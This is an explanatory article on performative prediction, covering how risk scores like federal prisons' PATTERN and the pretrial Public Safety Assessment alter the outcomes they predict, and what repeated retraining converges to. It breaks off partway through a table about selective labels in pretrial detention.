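# Performative prediction when risk scores change the outcomes they predict

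## How acting on a risk score can change the outcome it predicts

A prediction is performative when using it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default will usually charge that applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A hospital that predicts a patient will be readmitted within weeks may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well at home. In both cases, the recorded outcome is partly a result of how someone acted on the prediction.

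The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I apologize", which performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Economists recognized that predictions can change outcomes long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that altered the outcomes it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Machine learning researchers mostly treated their data as fixed until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) formulated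 the problem mathematically in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*.

### Building a risk score and checking it

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a stated outcome. US federal prisons use one called PATTERN, which they adopted after the First Step Act of 2018 required such a system. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) describes its parts, which are typical.

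The features are the facts about a person that go into the score. For PATTERN, they include age, criminal history, past violence and escapes, disciplinary reports in prison, schooling and the number of programmes completed. The label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train and test the model. PATTERN's main label is any return to federal custody or rearrest within three years of release, excluding most traffic offences. Developers fit the model by using past cases to decide how much each feature should count. In PATTERN, each person's points are added together, and cut-offs turn the total into a category.

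The category matters because it affects the intervention, which is whatever an institution does to a person because of the score. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes, or 15 days if they stay in the minimum or low category. The results on the general scale for the 35,136 men in the review, all of whom left prison in the 2019 fiscal year, were as follows.

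| Category | Points | Share of men at last assessment | Rearrested or returned within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 23.6% | 77.5% |

Developers judge a risk score mainly by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated risk and the observed frequency. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 30% risk of rearrest, about 30 of them should be rearrested. Discrimination is the ability to rank people correctly, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. PATTERN's AUC for men over three years was 0.775.

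A risk score can rank people well but be poorly calibrated. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes the predictions too low. PATTERN ranks people fairly well, but the National Institute of Justice found that Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners had lower recidivism than white prisoners with the same score on its general scale.

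### Two possible outcomes, one of them on record

Both measures compare the score with the label, and once someone acts on the score the label depends on the action. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For each person there is an outcome Y(0) that would follow without the intervention and an outcome Y(1) that would follow with it. Write T = 1 if the person receives the intervention and T = 0 if not. The outcome on file is then

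Y = T · Y(1) + (1 − T) · Y(0).

One of the two terms is always zero, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

Suppose 40% of a group of hospital patients would return within a month without follow-up visits, but only 20% would with them. A model fitted on old records correctly gives the group a 40% risk. The hospital visits everyone above a cut-off of 30%, so the whole group gets visits and 20% return. On the new records the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without the visits. If the hospital refits the model on the new records, the group's score falls to 20%, below the cut-off. The visits stop and the rate goes back to 40%. A central question in the theory that Perdomo and colleagues began is whether repeated refitting settles down or keeps swinging like this.

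The potential outcome a score should predict depends on the decision it informs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes decisions like a school's choice of whom to tutor, which depends on who would fail without tutoring, Y(0), from decisions like a bank's choice of whom to lend to, which depends on who would default if given the loan, Y(1). A model fitted to recorded outcomes estimates a mixture of the two, weighted by what past decision-makers did. The paper cites earlier work by Coston and others, which found that in cases like tutoring, such a model systematically underestimates the risk of the high-risk people who respond best to help, whom a school would most want to find.

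### Four routes from score to label

An intervention can change the outcome most directly by changing what people do or what happens to them. For example, the bank's higher interest rate increases borrowers' monthly payments, and some who could have afforded the ordinary rate cannot afford this one.

An intervention can also change what gets detected and recorded, whether or not the underlying facts change. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-examined a well-known audit of an algorithm that picked patients for a programme of extra medical care. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those in it. Among patients with high need, 39% of those outside the programme had low costs, compared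 with 13% of those in it. This fits the idea that enrolled patients see doctors more often and so incur higher costs regardless of their health. But patients were not assigned to the programme at random, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the patients who were enrolled and those who were not.

The same paper describes a hypothetical patient who is left out of the programme and has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If he had been included, he would not have had a heart attack, but a doctor would have wrongly diagnosed one. In such patients' records, the programme appears to cause heart attacks when it actually prevents them.

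A decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Courts learn whether a defendant would be rearrested before trial only if they release the defendant, and lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only for people who received a particular decision.

Finally, acting on a risk score can change the features used to calculate later scores. Federal prisoners are reassessed about once a year, and PATTERN's items include completed programmes. A prisoner in the low category earns more credit per month of programme work than one in the medium category, so he has a stronger reason to finish programmes, which can keep his next score down. This effect follows from the rules; the National Institute of Justice did not measure it. People can also change their features on purpose. *When Predictions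 Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who exaggerates her symptoms at discharge because she knows that high-risk patients get extra care. This kind of gaming is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Performativity is a broader idea because it does not require manipulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who all follow a traffic forecast onto the same clear road and congest it.

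These routes can work together, and the combination need not make matters worse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process they pass through and finds that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes its outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes its outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a pair of hospital examples. A model that puts a patient's chance of death very high can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A model that puts the chance of readmission high can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The two models could be equally good statistically. What differs is the sign of the intervention's effect on the predicted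 outcome, that is, whether Y(1) is more or less likely to be the bad outcome than Y(0). *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) works through the cases for a model with a single two-valued feature and reaches a matching condition. Use of the model is self-fulfilling wherever the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome, and it is never self-fulfilling where the treatment always lowers it. (The paper's definition also counts, trivially, the cases in which outcomes do not change.)

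A self-defeating prediction tends to look wrong in the data, as the hospital's 40% did, while a self-fulfilling one can look accurate. Suppose a bank predicts that 30% of a group will default, when only 20% would at the ordinary interest rate. The bank then charges the group a higher rate, which raises defaults to 30%. The prediction now looks perfectly calibrated in the bank's records, so checking it against them won't reveal the original error.

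A self-fulfilling prediction can still be inaccurate. If the bank had started with the correct 20% and still charged the higher rate, more borrowers would have defaulted than forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this version, in which the model ends up underestimating the risk. Refitting the model on the new records would raise the estimate.

A score in daily use can also leave the outcome it predicts almost unchanged, because the intervention has little effect. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) reports a field experiment at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefit. A model identified with reasonable accuracy people who were likely to face a reclamation, a demand to pay back benefit. The agency e-mailed 6,747 of them links to further information, but 2,682 never opened the message. The reclamation rate was 4.0% without the system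 and 3.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The strength of the feedback therefore has to be measured case by case.

### A poor proxy and a label the model helped to cause

Critics of risk scores often confuse the complaint that the label is a poor proxy for the outcome that matters with the complaint that using the model helped produce the label. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the decision affects the outcome. Measurement error can arise either way, but intervention effects and selective labels arise only if the decision affects the outcome.

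Rearrest can be a poor proxy for reoffending even before anyone acts on a risk score. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied violent offences with one offender and one victim that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. For simple assault, the arrest rate was under 35% in Arkansas and 82% in Vermont. If two people each commit one such assault after release, one could therefore be more than twice as likely as the other to be labelled as rearrested, purely because of where they live.

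Police arrested 36% of white robbery offenders and 19% of Black ones, largely because agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. For drug and traffic offences, which depend more on where police look, the same paper cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The racial bias in a rearrest label can therefore run in either direction, depending on the offence. The arrest figures also omit crimes that no one reported to the police, and some agencies may not report incidents that led to no arrest, which could explain part of the spread between states.

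A proxy can be poor without a feedback loop, as PATTERN's 2019 cohort shows. Those prisoners were released before the Bureau of Prisons began using the tool, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old files, so the scores could not have affected the rearrests. Most of PATTERN's items came from an older classification system that did apply to these prisoners while they were inside, and that system's effects may well be in the data. Ratings of online comments are a simpler case. The ratings may be a poor measure of how toxic a comment is, but a model's prediction does not change them.

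Death in hospital, by contrast, is measured about as well as any outcome can be, so it has hardly any proxy problem. But if doctors withdraw treatment because of a mortality score, the model still partly determines the label, and even perfect records would not prevent this.

The usual tests reveal neither fault, because they compare predictions with the same labels. A model can predict a proxy well and still predict the true outcome badly if the gap between them is not random, as *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes. Guerdan and colleagues take a useful exercise from Chouldechova and others, which is to imagine an oracle that predicts the label without error and list the worries that remain. An oracle for rearrest would still rate the Vermont offender as a far higher risk than the Arkansas one, and an oracle for death would correctly predict the death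 of every patient whose doctors stopped treatment because of its forecast.

The two faults also need different fixes. The Bureau of Prisons announced in 2023 that it would work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a label based on reconviction instead of rearrest, which might reduce some of the racial differences in PATTERN's predictions. But a better label would not correct for any effect of the time credits. Conversely, a careful estimate of what would happen without an intervention is still an estimate of arrests if it is based on arrest records. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues tested models on partly simulated data built from randomised trials in health care and employment. They found that models that corrected only one of the two problems remained considerably unreliable.

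Their method corrects both at once but requires some strong assumptions. The proxy's error rates can differ between treated and untreated people but not otherwise from person to person, and analysts must know those rates or be able to estimate them. Every kind of person must have had some chance of each decision. And no unrecorded factor can have influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is hard to believe when a doctor or a judge has met the person and acted on something that was never recorded.

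## Performative stability: what repeated retraining settles on

Even a model that corrects for both faults changes the next set of records once an institution acts on it. An agency that refits its risk score every year therefore fits it to data that last year's score helped produce. Whether the score eventually stops changing depends on how strongly outcomes respond to it and whether they respond gradually or in jumps.

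### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists first asked this question about a single published number. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which people hear and act on. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction ŷ between 0 and 1, and the outcome that follows is R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ.

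Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing. In a square, the horizontal axis shows the prediction, the vertical axis shows the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast at such a point comes true after publication. This follows from the intermediate value theorem, which Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends to several quantities at once.

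Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. Suppose a candidate's vote share is R(ŷ) = 0.66 − 0.2ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast share, so a higher forecast lowers the actual share. A forecast of 60% produces 54%, and a forecast of 50% produces 56%, but a forecast of 55% matches the result.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. The papers also required only that predictions match outcomes on average, which is a weak requirement for a risk score, since giving everyone the same average rate would meet it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found, however, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved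 economy unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### The distribution map and two standards for a model

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single forecast with a model that makes a prediction for each person. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. The distribution map, D, maps each θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that would appear if the institution used that model. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

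The definition does not specify the mechanism, so it covers changes in behaviour, in recording and in the features themselves. It assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever models came before it. That is a strong assumption for something like a criminal record, which accumulates. Later researchers have extended the theory to cases where earlier models also affect the distribution.

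A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

"Risk" here means expected loss, not a person's chance of rearrest. The parameter θ appears twice in the formula, once in the loss and once in the data. Holding the data fixed while θ varies gives one standard for a good model, and letting the data change with θ gives another.

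- A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_PS). Anyone who refits the model on those data gets the same model back.
- A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

An institution can test whether its model is stable by refitting it on its own records and seeing whether any other model does better on them. It can't test whether the model is optimal this way, because the records only describe the world under the model it used. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that certifying an optimum means evaluating every candidate on the data that would result from using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict it even though a better model may exist.

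The theory also needs a measure of how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W is the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to reshape one pile into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data, and ε = 0 means that the model has no effect on the data.

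Most risk scores fit a narrower description called outcome performativity. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) assumes that people's features come from a fixed distribution and that the chance of the outcome is a function p*(x, ŷ) of a person's features x and the prediction ŷ made about them. For example, a low predicted chance of graduating can bring a pupil extra help, but it doesn't change her past marks. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the same definition and allows the prediction to come from a human expert or a model.

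If the prediction takes only two values and each triggers a fixed decision, p*(x, 0) and p*(x, 1) are the chances that Y(0) and Y(1), the outcomes under the two decisions, are bad. Outcome performativity assumes that people don't change their features to get a better score, while the general distribution map allows for it.

### When retraining converges

Retraining means fitting each new model to the data the previous one produced. If G(θ) is the model that best fits D(θ), one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires ε-sensitivity and two properties of the loss function.

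The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction. There is then a single best fit, and any move away from it increases the loss. The loss must also be β-smooth in the data, meaning that moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to θ) by at most β.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds,

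‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

With εβ/γ = 0.5, ten rounds are enough to reduce the initial gap to less than a thousandth of its size. With εβ/γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees the same reduction only after 66 rounds, or 66 years for an agency that retrains once a year.

The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the following short version for two models θ and φ.

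1. G(φ) is the best fit to D(φ), so the average gradient at G(φ) is zero on those data.
2. Now evaluate the same model G(φ) on D(θ). The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. The average gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ on the new data.
3. Strong convexity means that, at a distance r from the best fit, the gradient is at least γr. The best fit to D(θ) is G(θ), so the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
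4. Combining the two bounds gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. Substituting that model for φ and applying the inequality k times gives the convergence rate.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold. In their example without strong convexity, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. But if the current θ is even slightly positive, so is y, and the best response is θ = −1. That makes y negative, and the best response is then θ = 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is, because a linear loss has no curvature to limit how far the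 model moves. They give separate counterexamples for a loss that is not smooth and for ε at or above γ/β.

Real institutions have a limited number of cases, so they can only estimate the best fit. With enough cases in each round, the model ends up close to the stable one and stays there, although the number of cases that the original proof requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data. Developers can also update a model in small steps instead of refitting it. Later work showed that these updates converge under the same condition, ε < γ/β, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Releasing a new version after every small update works well when feedback is weak. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that collecting more data between releases is faster when feedback is stronger.

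The data also rarely depend on the model alone. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share α of the data come from a source that the model does not affect, while the rest responds to the model. Retraining then shrinks gaps by a factor of (1 − α)εβ/γ, so the condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). For example, if εβ/γ is 1.5, the original guarantee does not apply, but drawing half of the data from the unaffected source lowers the factor to 0.75, which meets the relaxed condition.

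The outside source can drift, however, as crime rates or the job market do, and the stable model then drifts too. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when drift is slow but can do badly when conditions change quickly.

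### A coin whose bias depends on the score

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two standards with a biased coin. Suppose half of the people in a population belong to a high-risk group, with X = +1, and half to a low-risk group, with X = −1. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX, and the true chance is

½ + μX + εθX.

The term μX is the difference there would be between the groups without any score, and εθX is the effect of the score. When ε is positive, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, like the bank's interest rate. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

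The best fit to the data that θ produces is G(θ) = μ + εθ. Starting from a model that gives everyone 50%, retraining proceeds as follows.

| Round | θ | Prediction for the high-risk group | Share of the high-risk group with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

The stable value is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The distance to it falls from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002. Each distance is a fifth of the one before because the contraction factor in this example is ε = 0.2.

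The performatively optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. This model predicts 83% for the high-risk group, but only 77% have the outcome, so a calibration check would show that it is overconfident. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's, 0.183 compared with 0.1875.

The reason is that squared loss has two parts. If an event has a true chance p and the prediction is q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part is the unavoidable uncertainty, which is largest at p = 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. The stable model has no penalty, but its uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The optimal model's prediction for the high-risk group is more extreme than the true chance, which pushes that chance further from 50%. This lowers the uncertainty to 0.179 and adds a penalty of only 0.004.

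Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering: lowering prediction error by changing the outcomes. They separate it from learning by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ, introduced while a model φ is in use:

PR(θ) = [loss of θ on D(φ)] + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

The first bracket measures how well the new model fits present conditions, and the second measures the effect of changing those conditions. If the optimal coin model replaces the stable one, the first bracket is 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. The second is −0.0111, which more than offsets the worse fit, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

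If the outcome is loan default, steering here means about 17 more defaults per 1,000 people in the high-risk group and 17 fewer per 1,000 in the low-risk group. The total stays the same, but the gap between the groups widens, because outcomes are easier to predict when the groups differ more.

Ordinary retraining does not optimize for gains from steering outcomes, because each refit treats the latest data as fixed. Starting from the optimal value of 0.333, retraining moves to 0.267, then 0.253, and continues back towards 0.25. A method that rewards a system for what happens after it acts, such as reinforcement learning, can search directly for ways to steer outcomes.

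With ε = −0.2, the prediction is partly self-defeating, as when people with high scores get help. Retraining now gives 0.20, 0.16, 0.168, 0.1664 and so on, alternating above and below the stable value of 0.167 as it converges. At that value, the model predicts a 66.7% rate for the high-risk group, which matches the actual rate. The optimal value is lower, at about 0.143, where the model predicts 64.3% and the actual rate is 67.1%. Because the optimal model understates the high-risk group's risk, the group gets slightly less help and slightly more of its members have the bad outcome, but the model's loss is slightly lower (0.2214 compared with 0.2222).

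### A stable model can be the worst one available

In the coin example, the stable model is only slightly worse than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are within 2Lε/γ of each other if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. This bound tightens as feedback weakens, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that L is often large enough to make it useless.

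In a simple version of their counterexample, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are a single value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model approaches the stable value of 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at either end of the range. Starting from any nonzero θ, each round therefore makes the model worse and moves it closer to the worst model in the range. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in risk between the stable model and the best one arbitrarily large.

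The loss function in this example is a little artificial. It equals half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, minus z²/2, so it rewards large values of z as well as accuracy. The reward doesn't affect retraining because, on any fixed set of data, z²/2 is the same for every model. With squared error alone, the stable model would also be the optimal one here. The example is still relevant to institutions that care about outcomes as well as accuracy, such as a hospital that wants fewer deaths, because refitting doesn't account for benefits that come only from changing the data.

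Miller and colleagues conclude that retraining alone is inadequate and that developers should anticipate the response. They propose estimating how the population reacts to different models, then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. This is easiest if the performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, because a downhill search then finds the lowest point. They prove that it has this shape when the distribution map meets an extra condition and ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining to converge. The approach requires good knowledge of the response, which an institution can usually get only by trying different models on people. It also steers people wherever doing so lowers the loss.

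Even calibrated predictions can be stable but perform poorly. Perdomo proved that, under outcome performativity, one can always efficiently find predictions that match the observed rates overall and within every group on a chosen list, even if small changes in the predictions cause jumps in the outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, suitably calibrated predictions of this kind are also performatively stable under squared loss. Yet they can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

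An extreme case makes this plausible. Suppose a forecast is entirely self-fulfilling, so that an event forecast with probability p happens with probability p. Forecasting 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated and stable, but its expected squared loss is 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. Forecasting 0% for everyone, or 100% for everyone, reduces the loss to zero. If the event is default, these two optimal models have the same performative risk, even though nobody defaults under the first and everybody defaults under the second.

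A stable model can therefore do a great deal of harm, and it can also be unfair. Suppose the bank charges its higher interest rate, which raises a group's defaults from 20% to 30%, whenever it predicts a default rate above 25%. If its first model predicts 20% for one group and 30% for another, otherwise identical group, both predictions come true and refitting changes nothing. The second group keeps paying more and defaulting more only because its initial prediction was higher.

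Stability also does not make the label valid. In the coin example, a positive ε could mean that a high score drives people to reoffend, or that the police watch people with high scores more closely and record more of what they do. In both cases, retraining moves from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.248 and settles on 0.25. The theory concerns the recorded outcome, so a model can be perfectly stable on arrest records even when those records do not reflect how offending has changed.

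### Cut-offs and mixtures of models

Institutions often act on a score only when it passes a cut-off, so a small change in the score can cause a large change in outcomes. Suppose 40% of a group of people on probation would be rearrested without close supervision and 25% with it, and the agency supervises everyone with a score above 30%. As with the hospital's follow-up visits, the agency reverses its decision each time the model is retrained, so supervision switches on and off indefinitely.

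No stable score exists in this case. Any score above 30% produces a rate of 25%, and any score of 30% or below produces a rate of 40%, so the prediction never equals the outcome. In the 1954 drawing, this curve would jump over the diagonal without touching it. No finite ε describes the response, because two scores on either side of the cut-off can be arbitrarily close and still produce rates 15 points apart. Perdomo and colleagues gave an example of this kind in their original paper.

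Supervising a random two-thirds of the group would remove the mismatch. The overall rate would be ⅔ × 25% + ⅓ × 40% = 30%, which matches a score of 30%.

The agency can arrive at the same proportion without planning to if it refits the model on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. Suppose each round has the same number of people and the first is unsupervised. The pooled rate is 40% after the first round, so supervision begins. The rate falls to 32.5% after the second round and 30% after the third, when supervision stops for a round. This pattern repeats, so the score settles ever closer to 30% while supervision keeps switching on and off, running in two rounds out of every three.

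Farina and Perdomo (2026) turned this observation into a general theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They consider a mixture of models, in which the institution picks a model at random from a set for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

Their theorem uses regret, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A learning method has "no regret" if its regret divided by the number of rounds, T, shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive. Many standard methods have this property, including gradient descent for convex losses and, for strongly convex losses, refitting on all past data. Farina and Perdomo proved that an equal mixture of all the models such a method has used is stable to within its regret divided by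 T. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T for convex losses and roughly as fast as 1/T for strongly convex ones.

These methods work even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that responds to the model is no worse than such an opponent, so the theorem holds however strongly or abruptly people respond.

A single stable model is much harder to find. If outcomes respond strongly but without jumps, one still exists when the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters are bounded. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding it is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as computing equilibria in general games, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If the required precision is high enough, the problem is this hard even when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by an exponentially small amount.

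For losses that are strongly convex and smooth, the results fit together as follows.

| Response of outcomes to the model | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and gradual (εβ/γ below 1) | Exactly one, and retraining finds it | Always available |
| Strong but gradual (εβ/γ above 1) | Exists if the parameters are bounded, but may be infeasible to compute | Always available |
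| In jumps, as with a cut-off | May not exist | Always available |

A mixture can give people with identical records different scores by lot, and so different treatment, which a court or probation service might find hard to defend. A stable mixture also need not be optimal. In the probation example, the mixture has a squared loss of 0.21. A fixed score just above 30% would keep the whole group under supervision and have a loss of about 0.19, despite overstating the group's 25% risk. Steering outcomes in this way would also lead to fewer rearrests than the stable mixture.

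The first method also requires many releases, since the institution has to put each model into use and see how people respond. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give a procedure that needs far fewer. For a model with d parameters, it comes within δ of stability after roughly d · log(1/δ) releases, while the number for the earlier method grows as a power of 1/δ. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case if the required precision is high. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the institution can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters, and that model is also stable to within δ. But even the faster procedure needs dozens of releases or more for a score with dozens of parameters, which would take decades for an agency that updates its score once a year.

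## Pretrial detention: outcomes hidden and later outcomes changed

The theory of retraining assumes that an institution records an outcome for everyone it scores. Courts cannot do this for defendants they jail before trial, a problem known as selective labels. Detention can also make defendants lose their jobs or pressure them into pleading guilty, which may affect how often the police arrest them in later years and so alter the data from later cases.

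### The Public Safety Assessment

Courts in many parts of the United States score defendants with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record, some of which also count in combination.

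| Input | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | |
| Current offence is violent | | | Yes |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | Yes | |
| Prior felony conviction | | Yes | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | | Yes |
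| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed hearing in past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Each input adds points. The tool converts the points for missed hearings and for new arrests into separate scores from 1 to 6, and the points for violent arrest into a flag that is either present or absent. According to Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a defendant with a new-arrest score of 1 has a 91% chance of avoiding a new arrest before trial, and one with a score of 6 has a 47% chance.

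Each county decides how the scores affect release by drawing up a grid that matches every pair of scores to a presumptive release level, with a list of conditions for each level, according to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five levels, and a violence flag moves the defendant up one level.

The judge sees the scores and can depart from the grid. Often the judge sets money bail instead of ordering detention, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) cites federal figures showing that 34% of all felony defendants, or 90% of those detained, were in jail because they could not pay bail. Who ends up in jail therefore depends on the score, the judge's decision and whether the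 defendant can pay.

APPR defines a new arrest as an arrest "while on pretrial release", so a defendant who stays in jail until his case ends has no label. Checks of the tool's accuracy cover only people who were released, and can't show how well the scores rank people who stayed in jail. In one such check from South Dakota, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), the new-arrest score had fair validity and the missed-hearing score had poor validity, and both worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

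### How missing outcomes can reverse a ranking

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. If the court released all of them, 200 would each have a 30% chance of rearrest before trial and the other 800 would each have a 10% chance. A good risk score separates the two groups. The judges detain 160 of the 200 higher-risk defendants and release everyone else.

| Group | People | Released | Rearrested | Rearrested as share of whole group | Rearrested as share of those released |
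|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 40 | 12 | 6% | 30% |
| Low risk | 800 | 800 | 80 | 10% | 10% |

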